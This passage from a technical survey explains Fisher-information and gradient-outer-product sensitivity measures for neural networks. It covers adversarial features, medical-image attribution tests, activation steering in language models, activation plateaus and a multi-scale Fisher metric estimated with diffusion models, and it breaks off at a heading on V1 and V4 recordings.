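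A second example from Nakkiran shows that a network can be fragile even if the data contain no fragile features. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet18 that had fitted the wrong labels gave a different answer for almost every test image after changes of only 0.01.

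Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights and measured how much an adversarial change affected the copies' predictions. A large effect suggests that the change altered features all the networks had learned from the data, while a small effect suggests that it exploited a weakness of the original network alone. On CIFAR-10, the smallest successful attacks often exploited such weaknesses, while larger attacks mostly altered shared features.

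They also tested whether the changes still caused a wrong label after the small rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but images designed not to fool other networks returned to their original label 86% of the time.

These findings are relevant to the eigenvectors because F describes the effects of the smallest steps, where weaknesses specific to one network were most common. But the experiments used multi-step gradient attacks, so they don't show whether a top eigenvector is usually a weakness of one network or a direction learned from the data. Computing the top eigenvector for the same image in several networks trained from different starting weights could answer this. A direction learned from the data should reappear in most of them.

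Features that are useful to a classifier may not be useful by other standards. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the division between human and non-human features is partly artificial, because many non-robust features may respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

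### A test on medical images

Sengupta and Anastasio used the output metric to split medical images into sensitive and insensitive parts. The sensitive part is the image's projection onto the leading eigenvectors of F, and the insensitive part is the remainder. Both parts have a value for every pixel, and they add up to the original image.

They studied three tasks:

- **Retinal scans.** The networks distinguished healthy retinas from two kinds of abnormality: drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and abnormal blood vessels. The training set had 2,000 images per class and the test set 100.
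- **Chest X-rays.** The networks detected enlarged hearts, with 800 training images and 70 test images per class.
- **Simulated brain scans.** The networks detected a faint artificial spot placed at random in the brain's white matter. There were 8,904 training images and 1,113 test images.

For each task, the researchers trained VGG16 and ResNet18 from ten random starting points. Average precision and recall were 0.96 to 0.98 on the retinal and brain scans and 0.77 to 0.80 on the X-rays. On the brain scans, a smaller network with three convolutional layers produced sensitivity maps concentrated around the artificial spot. This is useful evidence because they knew where the spot was.

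To test whether the maps identified pixels that affected the answer, Sengupta and Anastasio replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of each image's pixels with random noise. In one version, they replaced the pixels that had the largest values in the sensitive map, and in the other, those that had the smallest values in the insensitive map. They calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, after each replacement and divided the score for the insensitive pixels by the score for the sensitive ones. If noise in the insensitive pixels left the score at 0.9 and noise in the sensitive pixels lowered it to 0.6, the ratio would be 1.5.

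The Fisher maps had the highest ratio for every task and classifier. The other methods were DeepSHAP, which divides credit for the output among the pixels, and five variants of class activation mapping, which highlights image regions using a network's internal activations.

The maps also differed between architectures of similar accuracy. In the X-ray examples, VGG16's sensitive area was concentrated near the edges of the heart, while ResNet18's was more spread out. The researchers caution that this is a difference in local behaviour and not evidence that either network uses more medically appropriate features.

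In another test, they altered the images with a one-step gradient attack and compared the maps before and after. The sensitive Fisher maps changed more than those of any competing method. On the retinal scans and X-rays, the average correlation between the original and altered maps was close to zero.

### What the pixel test measures

Two of the three tasks, the X-rays and brain scans, have only two classes, so F has a single eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, u = ∇s/|∇s|. The sensitive part of an image x is then (uᵀx)u. This is the gradient multiplied by one number, so ranking pixels by absolute value gives the same order in both maps. For these two tasks, the test therefore compared a plain gradient map with other attribution methods. The test had no separate gradient map for any task, so even the three-class result doesn't show that the Fisher matrix improves on the gradient.

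The test also never moves an image along an eigenvector. It replaces pixels with noise, which can change each one by a large amount, and the combined effect of many replacements depends on their signs. Suppose the logit difference has slopes of 3 and −3 with respect to the two most sensitive pixels in an image. Raising both by the same amount leaves the logit difference unchanged, but a step along the eigenvector would raise one and lower the other. The pixel test shows that noise in sensitive places tends to harm the classifier's performance, but it doesn't test the pattern of changes that distinguishes an eigenvector from a list of pixels.

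The way the test chooses insensitive pixels is also a problem. An X-ray has more than a million pixels, and removing the sensitive part eliminates only one direction from this space. Unless the image resembles the gradient, the insensitive map is therefore nearly identical to the image, and its smallest values are where the image is close to zero. If black is stored as zero, these are the darkest pixels, such as the background around the body, however sensitive the network is to them.

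The competing methods produce only one map each, so the researchers took both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels from that map. This means the pixels in the numerator of the ratio were chosen by a different rule for the Fisher method, which could have helped or hurt its result, depending on how noise in dark areas affects the classifier. A fairer comparison would use the same insensitive pixels for every method, or report only the damage from replacing the sensitive ones.

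The near-zero correlation after an attack can also be interpreted in two ways. Sengupta and Anastasio say that a map of local sensitivity should change when the attack changes the network's local behaviour, but they don't treat the low correlation as evidence that the map is faithful. The low correlation also means that two almost identical images can have unrelated maps, so we may learn little from a map about anything beyond one exact image. The average could even be near zero if the maps keep their pattern but some change sign, because (uᵀx)u changes sign whenever uᵀx does.

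A more direct test would be to move each image along its leading eigenvectors and, for comparison, along random directions and the plain gradient. Each step should be as large as the differences between real images along that direction. If such a step rarely changes the output, the direction has little effect in practice, however large its eigenvalue.

### Averaging over many inputs

Some of these problems arise because an eigenvector of F describes a single input. Averaging over a dataset gives a summary of the network as a whole. For a network with one output f, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

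M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the average squared slope of f along u. With several outputs, the average of DᵀD replaces M. Averaging the gradients themselves would be less informative, because a slope of 1 at half the inputs and −1 at the other half would average to zero.

Engineers use the same matrix to simplify models with many inputs. They call the space spanned by its leading eigenvectors the active subspace, study how the output varies within it, and ignore the other directions. The Poincaré inequality justifies this. If the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the output variance that remains after fixing the coordinates in the active subspace is, on average, at most the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

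The inequality guarantees that the output barely varies along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, but not that it varies much along one with a large eigenvalue. The ripple in the earlier example has an average squared slope of 50 but a variance of only 0.00005.

Averaging helps when a large part of each input's gradient isn't shared with other inputs. Suppose a network's input has 1,000 dimensions, and the gradient at every input is the sum of a component of length 1 along a fixed direction v and a component of length 3 in a random direction. At any single input, v accounts for only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length, so the top eigenvector points mostly along the random component. Averaging over many inputs spreads the random component's squared length of 9 across all 1,000 dimensions. The top eigenvector is then close to v, with an eigenvalue of about 1.009, while every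 other eigenvalue is about 0.009.

Averaging can also hide directions that matter for particular inputs. A network that detects a small spot anywhere in an image may be sensitive only to the pixels around the spot. If the spot is equally likely to appear at each of 100 separate locations, the AGOP has 100 equal eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors don't show where the network is sensitive in any one image. The artificial spots in the brain scans pose this problem.

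Averaging can also hide directions that matter for only a few images. If the output has slope 1 along v for every image, and slope 5 along another direction for 1% of images and slope 0 for the rest, the average squared slopes are 1 and 0.25. The AGOP therefore ranks v first, although the squared slope along the second direction is 25 times as large as along v for the images that depend on it. Computing separate averages for different classes or groups of images can reduce this problem.

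Averaging the output metric has a different effect, because F is much larger for uncertain predictions. Suppose a two-class network has the same logit slope for 100 images. It gives the more likely class a probability of 99.99% for 99 of them and gives each class 50% for the other one. That one image contributes 96% of the trace of the average matrix. An AGOP computed from the logits gives all 100 images equal weight.

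### The AGOP and the learned weights

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, reported that the AGOP is closely related to the weights networks learn. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, WᵀW describes how strongly that layer responds to each input direction. In several types of trained network, WᵀW was similar to the AGOP, up to a constant factor and sometimes a power.

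Part of this relationship follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, and the AGOP is

M = Wᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] W

Any input direction that has no effect on the first layer therefore has a zero eigenvalue in both WᵀW and M. If the later layers are equally sensitive to every first-layer unit, and their sensitivities to different units are uncorrelated, the matrix in the middle is proportional to the identity, so WᵀW and M have the same eigenvectors.

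The chain rule doesn't guarantee that WᵀW and the AGOP match. A unit with large incoming weights and no outgoing ones adds to WᵀW but not to M. Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the earlier two-unit example, also changes WᵀW but not the AGOP. The similarity must depend on how training distributes the weights.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP to improve kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing new inputs with training examples. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of distance. Theirs made predictions, computed the AGOP, used it to give the sensitive directions more weight when measuring distance, and repeated the process. This is stronger evidence that the leading directions are useful, because the method relies on them to make predictions.

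A large eigenvalue can also come from the network's architecture, even before training. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) studies a related matrix called the average geometry. This matrix is the outer product of the gradient, averaged over many possible training runs and over inputs, which were Gaussian noise instead of real images. In an untrained, fully connected ReLU network, the matrix is proportional to the identity, so all its eigenvalues are equal. In a residual network, it is concentrated in a limited set of directions.

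A test of whether this matters used two classes of points that formed two concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space. All the other dimensions contained only noise. A fully connected network could learn the task whatever the plane's orientation, but ResNet18 rarely generalised when the orientation was random. In the illustrated example, ResNet18 succeeded when both axes of the plane lay in directions favoured by the untrained network. When only one axis did, it fitted the training data using noise from other dimensions and failed to generalise.

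Movahedi and colleagues also analysed how the average geometry changes at the very start of training. For linear regression with random starting weights, the change is a negative multiple of the input covariance. The random weights produce random predictions, which training first reduces, fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Averaging over the starting weights removes the effect of the labels. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the change also approaches a multiple of the input covariance.

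The trained weights depend on the labels, at least in linear regression, where they converge to the values that best predict those labels. But the early changes show that input variation and architecture can shape the average gradients before the labels have much influence. Comparing a trained network's AGOP with that of the same architecture before training helps separate what the network has learned from what it started with.

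### Comparing whole networks

Researchers also compare networks by averaging sensitivity over a dataset, and the result can depend on the type of average. Zhang and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue of the output metric for each of 500 images and summarised these eigenvalues with two scores. The first is the average eigenvalue, and a lower value suggests a more robust network. The second is the average of 1 divided by the eigenvalue, and a higher value suggests a more robust network.

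On CIFAR-10, the two scores ranked ResNet18 and a vision transformer in opposite orders. The average eigenvalue rated the transformer more robust (0.61, compared with 0.77 for ResNet18), while the average reciprocal rated ResNet18 more robust (125, compared with 77 for the transformer). ResNet18 was more robust in direct attacks, with the CW attack succeeding on 23% of its images, compared with 39% for the transformer.

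The scores disagree because the average eigenvalue gives most weight to images the network is unsure about, while the average reciprocal gives most weight to those it is most confident about. For VGG16, the average reciprocal was 97,686, almost 800 times the value for ResNet18. A single image with an eigenvalue of 0.00000002 could produce an average that large over 500 images. The median, which Wei and colleagues report, is less affected by such extremes, although it still depends on how confident the network is.

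None of these scores compares directions. Two networks can have the same average eigenvalue even if one responds to an object's shape and the other to the background. Comparing their AGOPs would reveal this difference if it were consistent across images and both networks used the same inputs and pixel scale. But AGOPs only measure sensitivity to very small changes, so we would also need to know how much the images vary along each direction to tell whether the difference affects the networks' answers.

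## Using the metric inside language models

Unlike an image, a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, because a language model reads it as discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers therefore take derivatives with respect to the vectors that the model computes from the tokens. The first of these vectors are the embeddings, one per token, which the model looks up in a table. Each later layer produces a new activation vector at every position in the text. Any of these vectors can serve as the input x, with the remaining layers as the network and the next token as the response. Most points in these vector spaces don't correspond to any text, so the metric also covers changes that no prompt could produce.

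### The softmax metric and its pullback

Let a be the vector of activations at the last position after the final layer. The model multiplies a by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row u_y for each token y, and applies the softmax function to get the next-token distribution p. The logits are Ua, so their Jacobian is U, and the output Fisher metric becomes

F_final = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

This is the covariance under p of the rows of U, called unembedding vectors, around their average ū = Σₖ pₖuₖ. For an earlier layer, let D be the Jacobian of the map from that layer's activations to a. By the chain rule, the metric there is the pullback

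F_early = Dᵀ F_final D

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "is", "was" and "and", with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). At a = (2, 0) the logits are 2, −2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117, and

F_final = [0.16 −0.20; −0.20 0.41]

The eigenvalues are 0.52 and 0.05. The top eigenvector is about (1, −1.8), close to the difference between the rows for "is" and "and", the two most likely tokens. The token "was" is so unlikely that it barely affects this eigenvector. So at the final layer, the leading eigenvectors mostly reflect which tokens are the main candidates to come next.

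If the remaining layers triple the first activation and leave the second unchanged, D = [3 0; 0 1] and F_early = [1.43 −0.60; −0.60 0.41]. The top eigenvector is now about (1, −0.46), which points mostly along the first activation instead of the second.

### Dual steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. A common method adds a multiple of a linear probe β to the activation a. The probe is a vector for which βᵀa plus a constant gives the log-odds of a concept, such as past rather than present tense. In the example, β = (−2, 0) gives the log-odds of "was" against "is" exactly, and adding multiples of it moves a from (2, 0) towards (−2, 0). At the midpoint, (0, 0), all three logits are zero and the probability of "and" has risen from 12% to 33%, although the aim was only to change the tense.

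In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose adding β to the average unembedding vector ū instead, which they call dual steering. In the example, ū = (p_is − p_was, 2p_and). Adding a multiple of (−2, 0) moves probability from "is" to "was" and leaves "and" at 12%. The corresponding path through activation space is curved and passes through (0, −0.66), where the two verbs are equally likely. Since a small step δ changes ū by F_final δ, each step along the path solves F_final δ = εβ for a small ε.

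They proved that, among all final-layer activations with a chosen probe value, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original. The gradient of this divergence with respect to a is the change in ū, which must be parallel to β at the constrained minimum.

The theorem requires two more assumptions to conclude that dual steering also disturbs other concepts least. The probe must give the correct concept probability at every activation, and every word pair must have the same odds, so that the odds of "was" against "is" equal those of "had" against "has". Park and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail in practice.

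They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, using web text and more than 300 word pairs for concepts such as verb form and English versus French. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. Dual steering and adding the vector directly both raised the probability of the target concept almost to 1, but dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs, the distribution over everything unrelated to the concept, and the ranking within that distribution. When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs by adding the vector directly, a picture containing both animals temporarily became the most probable match.

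Adding the vector directly also worked well in some cases, particularly when nearly all the probability was already on the word pairs. When a prediction is so confident that "was" has almost no probability, F_final is nearly singular and the dual steering equation for δ may have no usable solution, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F_final.

### FishBack and the shape of the metric in earlier layers

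*FishBack* (Wang and Zhao, 2026) extends this approach to earlier layers. Let q = Dᵀβ be the probe pulled back to the earlier layer. To second order, the step that changes the concept by a given amount with the least KL divergence is proportional to F_early⁺q, where F_early⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and sends the null directions to zero.

This equation divides the component of q along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. It therefore favours directions to which the output is less sensitive, whereas a search for features favours the most sensitive directions. In the three-token example, the first step of dual steering is only about 3 degrees from the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. Successful steering is thus evidence that the metric measures side effects well, but not that its leading eigenvectors are features.

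Wang and Zhao also measured how far the metric is from Euclidean, using the relative error of the multiple of the identity matrix that fits it best. On GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activations per position, this error was over 97% at all four layers they studied. The abstract calls it a spectral-norm error, but the formula and measurements use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the spectral norm, the relative error of the best fit can't exceed 50%.

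The Frobenius error is large whenever a few eigenvalues dominate. It would be 71% even if half the eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero. The effective dimension, calculated from the entropy of the eigenvalues, is easier to interpret. It ranged from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, or 2% to 17% of the total number of dimensions. For two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although the researchers estimated only the 50 leading directions.

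The choice of texts could explain part of this concentration. For steering, Wang and Zhao selected positions where the three most likely tokens had at least 70% of the probability. If three tokens had all the probability, the metric would have at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Concentration can also arise without training, as in the random networks that Karakida and colleagues analysed.

The steering tests used three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The researchers brought each method to the same concept probability and compared how much the distribution over unrelated tokens had changed. On GPT-2 Small, the median KL divergence for five existing methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times that of FishBack. Replacing the metric with the identity matrix raised the divergence by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, the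 factor was 1.8 for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. The difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested in these two models.

The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen, the version without the metric reached 23% to 36% of targets, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack, so the factor of 2.5 comes from a minority of cases. FishBack's steps also included a fixed share of q to ensure progress, so the experiments didn't test the exact optimum from the theorem.

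In both steering studies, the researchers chose the concepts in advance and supplied the word pairs. The results show that the directions were effective, but not that someone could use the metric alone to find directions with a recognisable meaning.

### Predicting the effect of a reworded prompt

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how well the metric predicts the effect of changing a word. They wrote messages from imaginary bank customers, selected 200 and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. They then compared several measures of the distance between prompts with the actual KL divergence between the next-token distributions, averaged over both directions. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with this divergence, calculated within each group of 51 prompts and averaged across groups, where 1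 is a perfect ranking.

| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the metric's lengths at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length along the straight path between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The metric at a single prompt missed much of the effect. When Cavanagh and colleagues used only the original message to rank its 50 rewordings, the metric's correlation on GPT-2 was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen it was 0.22, almost the same as for Euclidean distance.

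One reason is that the metric changes between the two prompts. The Fisher length of the same small step was larger near the middle of the path than at the ends, by a factor of about 1.6 on Qwen and about four on GPT-2. Embeddings at these intermediate points don't belong to any token. In one message to Qwen, "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made the model reply in French. This was the largest change among the 50 rewordings, but it ranked 26th by the metric at the original message and second by the length along the path.

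The path calculation is useful as a test of the metric, but it doesn't save any work. It requires running the model on the reworded prompt, and comparing the outputs directly is exact and takes less computation. The local measurements are informative when added up along the path, but a single measurement can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of replacing one word.

Wang and Zhao had a more encouraging result in a small synthetic softmax model. The steering direction they computed at one point stayed almost parallel to the exact optimum, even for steps at least 80 times as long as those for which they could guarantee that the quadratic formula holds. Cavanagh and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't hold for every large change in a real language model.

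### Activation plateaus and sensitive directions

Real activations often sit on a plateau, where small changes barely affect the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when activations from different prompts were blended after the first layer, the output stayed nearly constant over a region and then changed sharply at its boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. The regions of stable output were therefore much larger than the regions in which the network is linear.

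On a plateau, F is small for the same reason as in a saturated unit, and it does not indicate how near the boundary is. Its eigenvectors rank directions by the slight slopes at the current point, and this ranking may differ from a ranking by distance to the boundary.

F also assigns the same sensitivity to a step and its reverse, which conflicts with a reported result for larger steps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Removing one direction's contribution and doubling it are steps of equal length in opposite directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that Lindsey found removal harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling did.

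Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of the plateaus. They rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction until a late layer's response crossed a threshold. Then they repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the boundary with the formula

w₁|v₁|ᵏ + w₂|v₂|ᵏ = constant

Here v₁ and v₂ are the sizes of the change along the two directions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. If k = 2, the boundary is an ellipse and mixing the directions carries no penalty. If k is larger, a mixture must be longer to reach the boundary. For two equally sensitive directions and k = 2.4, an even mixture has to be about 6% longer than a step along either direction alone.

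The average k was 2.42 for directions constructed from pairs of prompts differing in one concept, such as gender or wealth. The average was 2.28 for SAE directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for principal components and two kinds of random direction. The concept directions also had k above 2 in five other language models. In a toy network with known features, k was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them.

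Researchers often assume that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The Fisher metric F can't single out all of these features. Suppose three features lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane. If a quadratic form such as F is equally sensitive to all three, it is equally sensitive to every direction in the plane, so no feature stands out. If its sensitivity does vary with direction, it peaks only twice per full turn (k = 2), at opposite ends of one line. F also has only two orthogonal eigenvectors in the plane, so they can't match all three features.

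A value of k above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high k and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus might result from general robustness instead of a mechanism that protects particular features.

They also tested MELBO, a method that searches for the direction in which a step changes a later layer the most. For an extremely small step, this search would return the top eigenvector of DᵀD, but MELBO uses larger steps. Earlier work found that its directions could steer models in interpretable ways. The MELBO directions had an average k of 2.21 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 2.42). This is some evidence that sensitive directions can be meaningful, but it comes from steps large enough to leave the plateau, while F is defined by infinitesimal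 steps.

### Curved paths through activation space

A direction that is correct at one point may not lead to the desired output further away. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For the days of the week, the curve formed a loop. They fitted a second curve through the model's output distributions without steering, then steered the activations from one answer to another along either the first curve or a straight line.

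The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that weren't adjacent along the straight line. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where no day's activations lie. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. Averaged over the four tasks, outputs along the straight lines were 2.8 times as far from the curve of normal outputs as those along the curves.

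They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their own curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for straight lines, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24. The search used only 32 of the dimensions in which the activations varied most, which may have helped the paths match the activation curve.

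F computed at Monday describes only small steps from Monday, so none of its eigenvectors can describe the whole loop. Following a curved path requires recomputing the metric along the way. Wang and Zhao did this at every step on GPT-2 Small. On the larger models, they kept the Jacobian from the starting point and updated only the softmax metric and the probe direction, because recomputing the approximate Jacobian took about 30 times as long and made the results less accurate.

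## Replacing infinitesimal changes with changes of every size

F is a misleading measure of sensitivity around ripples, plateaus and folds because it depends only on how the response changes over an infinitesimal step. To measure sensitivity at a larger scale, one can add random noise to the input and measure how much the response reveals about the noisy version. The more noise is added, the larger the differences between inputs that it hides. Adding up the sensitivity that remains at every noise level gives the exact mutual information, even in codes where the small-noise approximation fails.

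### An exact identity

Let X_t = X + √t Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, so that t is the variance of the blur. The response still comes from the clean input X. F_t is the Fisher matrix of the response with respect to the blurred input X_t. It uses the distribution p(r|x_t), which averages p(r|x) over all the clean inputs that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each one is. Laquitaine and colleagues prove that

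I(r; x) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E[Tr F_t(X_t)] dt

in nats. At t = 0, F_t is the ordinary F. The identity requires only that p(x) and p(x|r) have finite means and variances. It also holds for discrete inputs such as words represented by vectors, because X_t is continuous even when X isn't.

The proof follows the information as the blur grows. I(r; X_t) equals I(r; x) at t = 0 and falls to zero as noise swamps the input, so I(r; x) is the sum of all the losses along the way. Since I(r; X_t) = h(X_t) − h(X_t|r), the loss depends on how fast the two entropies grow. De Bruijn's identity gives the rate at which Gaussian noise raises the entropy of any variable:

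dh(X_t)/dt = −½ E[Tr ∇² log p(X_t)]

A sharply peaked density has a strongly curved logarithm, so noise raises its entropy quickly. Applying the identity to both entropies and subtracting gives

−dI(r; X_t)/dt = −½ E[Tr ∇²(log p(X_t|r) − log p(X_t))]

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is log p(r|X_t) − log p(r), and log p(r) doesn't depend on X_t. The average second derivative of the log-likelihood is −F_t, so the rate of loss is ½ E[Tr F_t]. Integrating over t gives the result.

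### From one number to a metric

The identity gives one number for the whole code. Azeglio and colleagues keep the full matrix at each input, which they call the multi-scale Fisher information matrix:

G(x) = ∫₀^∞ E_z[F_t(x + √t z)] dt

Averaging F_t over blurred versions of x at each level of blur, then adding up the results, gives G. The average trace of G is twice the mutual information.

Azeglio and colleagues arrived at this formula by asking how distances between inputs should shrink when blurring begins, and setting three requirements. First, no distance may grow, because blurring can't make inputs easier to distinguish. Second, the shrinkage at x may depend only on p(r|x) and its first derivatives there, because a tiny blur mixes x only with its immediate neighbours. Third, the shrinkage must stay the same under any transformation of the responses that preserves all their information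 about the input.

These are the conditions of Čencov's theorem, so the rate of shrinkage must be proportional to F. The same rule has to hold for inputs that are already blurred, and with the constant set to 1 this gives

(∂/∂t + ½∇²) G_t = −F_t

where ∇² here is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to x. A fourth requirement is that all distances are zero if the responses don't depend on the input, as happens after infinite blurring. Solving the equation backwards from that end point gives the integral for G. The theorem that singles out F when the metric itself must be local therefore singles out G when only the loss of distance must be local.

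The result also depends on blurring with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. This blur treats all positions and directions alike, and blurring by t₁ and then t₂ is the same as blurring once by t₁ + t₂. The paper describes it as the only blur that meets these two conditions, but Cauchy noise, which makes occasional very large jumps, also meets them. Gaussian noise is the only choice if a tiny blur must also mix each input only with nearby inputs, an assumption behind the second condition.

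G can be interpreted directly as magnification. For each input in a large sample, we divide the distance to its nearest neighbour under G by the ordinary Euclidean distance. The mutual information is the average square of this ratio, multiplied by half the number of input dimensions.

Half the trace of G(x) is also the measure Laquitaine and colleagues use for the information a code carries about an individual input. Because it is never negative and the contributions of successive neurons add up, further processing of the responses can't increase the information about any input. A similar measure based on work by Kong and colleagues averages over responses to the clean input instead of the blurred one and isn't additive.

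Unlike F, this measure depends on which inputs are common. Laquitaine and colleagues considered inputs that cluster around −1 and 1, and a neuron with a linear tuning curve and constant noise. F is the same everywhere for this neuron, but the local information is highest at 0, where a small change in the input can shift the observer's belief from one cluster to the other. They also simulated 49 neurons responding to MNIST digits. F was high in blobs at the centres of the neurons' receptive fields (the parts of the image to which they respond), while the local information was concentrated along the edges of the digit.

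### A check on the linear Gaussian channel

Suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian input has variance s² and the ordinary Fisher information is λ. After blurring,

F_t = λs⁴ / [(s² + t)(s² + t + λs²t)]

This doesn't depend on x, so averaging over blurred inputs changes nothing, and the integral is

G = ln(1 + λs²)

Half of this is the exact mutual information of the channel.

The formula for F_t also shows which scales contribute to G. If λs² is large, F_t is about 1/t whenever t lies between the noise variance 1/λ and the input variance s², so each tenfold increase in t within that range adds about 2.3 to G. G is therefore larger for directions with a wider range of scales between the smallest change the response can resolve and the largest change that usually occurs.

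In the earlier two-component example, F ranked the components in the wrong order, but G ranks them correctly. The first component has λ = 10⁴ and s² = 10⁻⁶. Its F_t starts at 10,000 but falls to about a quarter of that by t = 10⁻⁶, and its G is only 0.01. The second component has λ = 1 and s² = 100, and its G is 4.6.

G also corrects the ranking for the ripple x + 0.01 sin(1000y) with σ = 0.1, which the generalised eigenproblem doesn't. Blurring y with a standard deviation of 0.003 reduces the ripple to about 1% of its size, so its steep slopes contribute to G only over a very narrow range of t. If x has a standard deviation of 1 and y varies over many periods of the ripple, G is about 4.6 along x and 0.007 along y. G also distinguishes a folded tuning curve from a straight one with the same F, because F_t differs between the two curves once the blur reaches across the fold.

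With several input components, the integral for a linear Gaussian channel is

G = log C − log C_post

where C is the covariance of the inputs, C_post = (C⁻¹ + F)⁻¹ is the covariance that remains after seeing the response, and the logarithms are matrix logarithms. If C and F have the same eigenvectors, each eigenvalue of G is ln(1 + λs²) for that direction.

### Estimating G with a diffusion model

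For photographs, nobody can calculate p(r|x_t) directly, because that requires averaging over every image that might lie behind a blurred one. Azeglio and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting F_t in terms of guesses about the clean image:

F_t(x_t) = Cov[x̂(x_t, r)]/t²

Here x̂(x_t, r) is the average clean image given both the blurred image x_t and the response r, and the covariance is over responses to x_t. If x̂ varies with the response, the response carries information about the clean image that the blurred image lacks, along the directions in which x̂ varies.

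A diffusion model can supply these guesses. It is a network trained to remove noise from images, and a conditional diffusion model also receives other data, here the neural responses. The estimate for one image takes several steps:

1. Add noise to the image and remove it again without using any response.
2. Feed the denoised image to a model of the neurons and draw two noisy responses.
3. Denoise the noisy image twice, once with each response, and subtract one result from the other.
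4. Repeat with 200 noise samples at each of 24 noise levels, then find the directions in which the differences are largest.

Training each diffusion model took about 30 GPU-hours, and estimating G then took about 30 seconds per image.

In the second step, the responses should come from many clean images that fit the noisy one. Drawing such images would take too long, so Azeglio and colleagues use a single denoised image instead. They argue that this does little harm because the error is largest with heavy blur, where F_t is small.

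The linear Gaussian channel suggests that the error can be large. There, the shortcut replaces ln(1 + λs²) with λs²/(1 + λs²), which can never exceed 1:

| λs² | Exact G | G with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

The error matters once the blur is larger than the response noise, and well-encoded directions gain most of their G at those scales. The order of the directions is still correct in this channel, but the best-encoded ones become almost equal, so small errors elsewhere could change their order.

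Another result suggests caution about the eigenvalues. Laquitaine and colleagues had compared a guess that used the response with one that didn't, whereas the new method compares two guesses that both use responses. When Azeglio and colleagues tried both methods on the same images, the largest eigenvalue typically differed by a factor of about 10, and the factor varied from image to image. Repeated estimates from the new method had 80% to 95% less variance.

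### A test on recordings from V1 and V4

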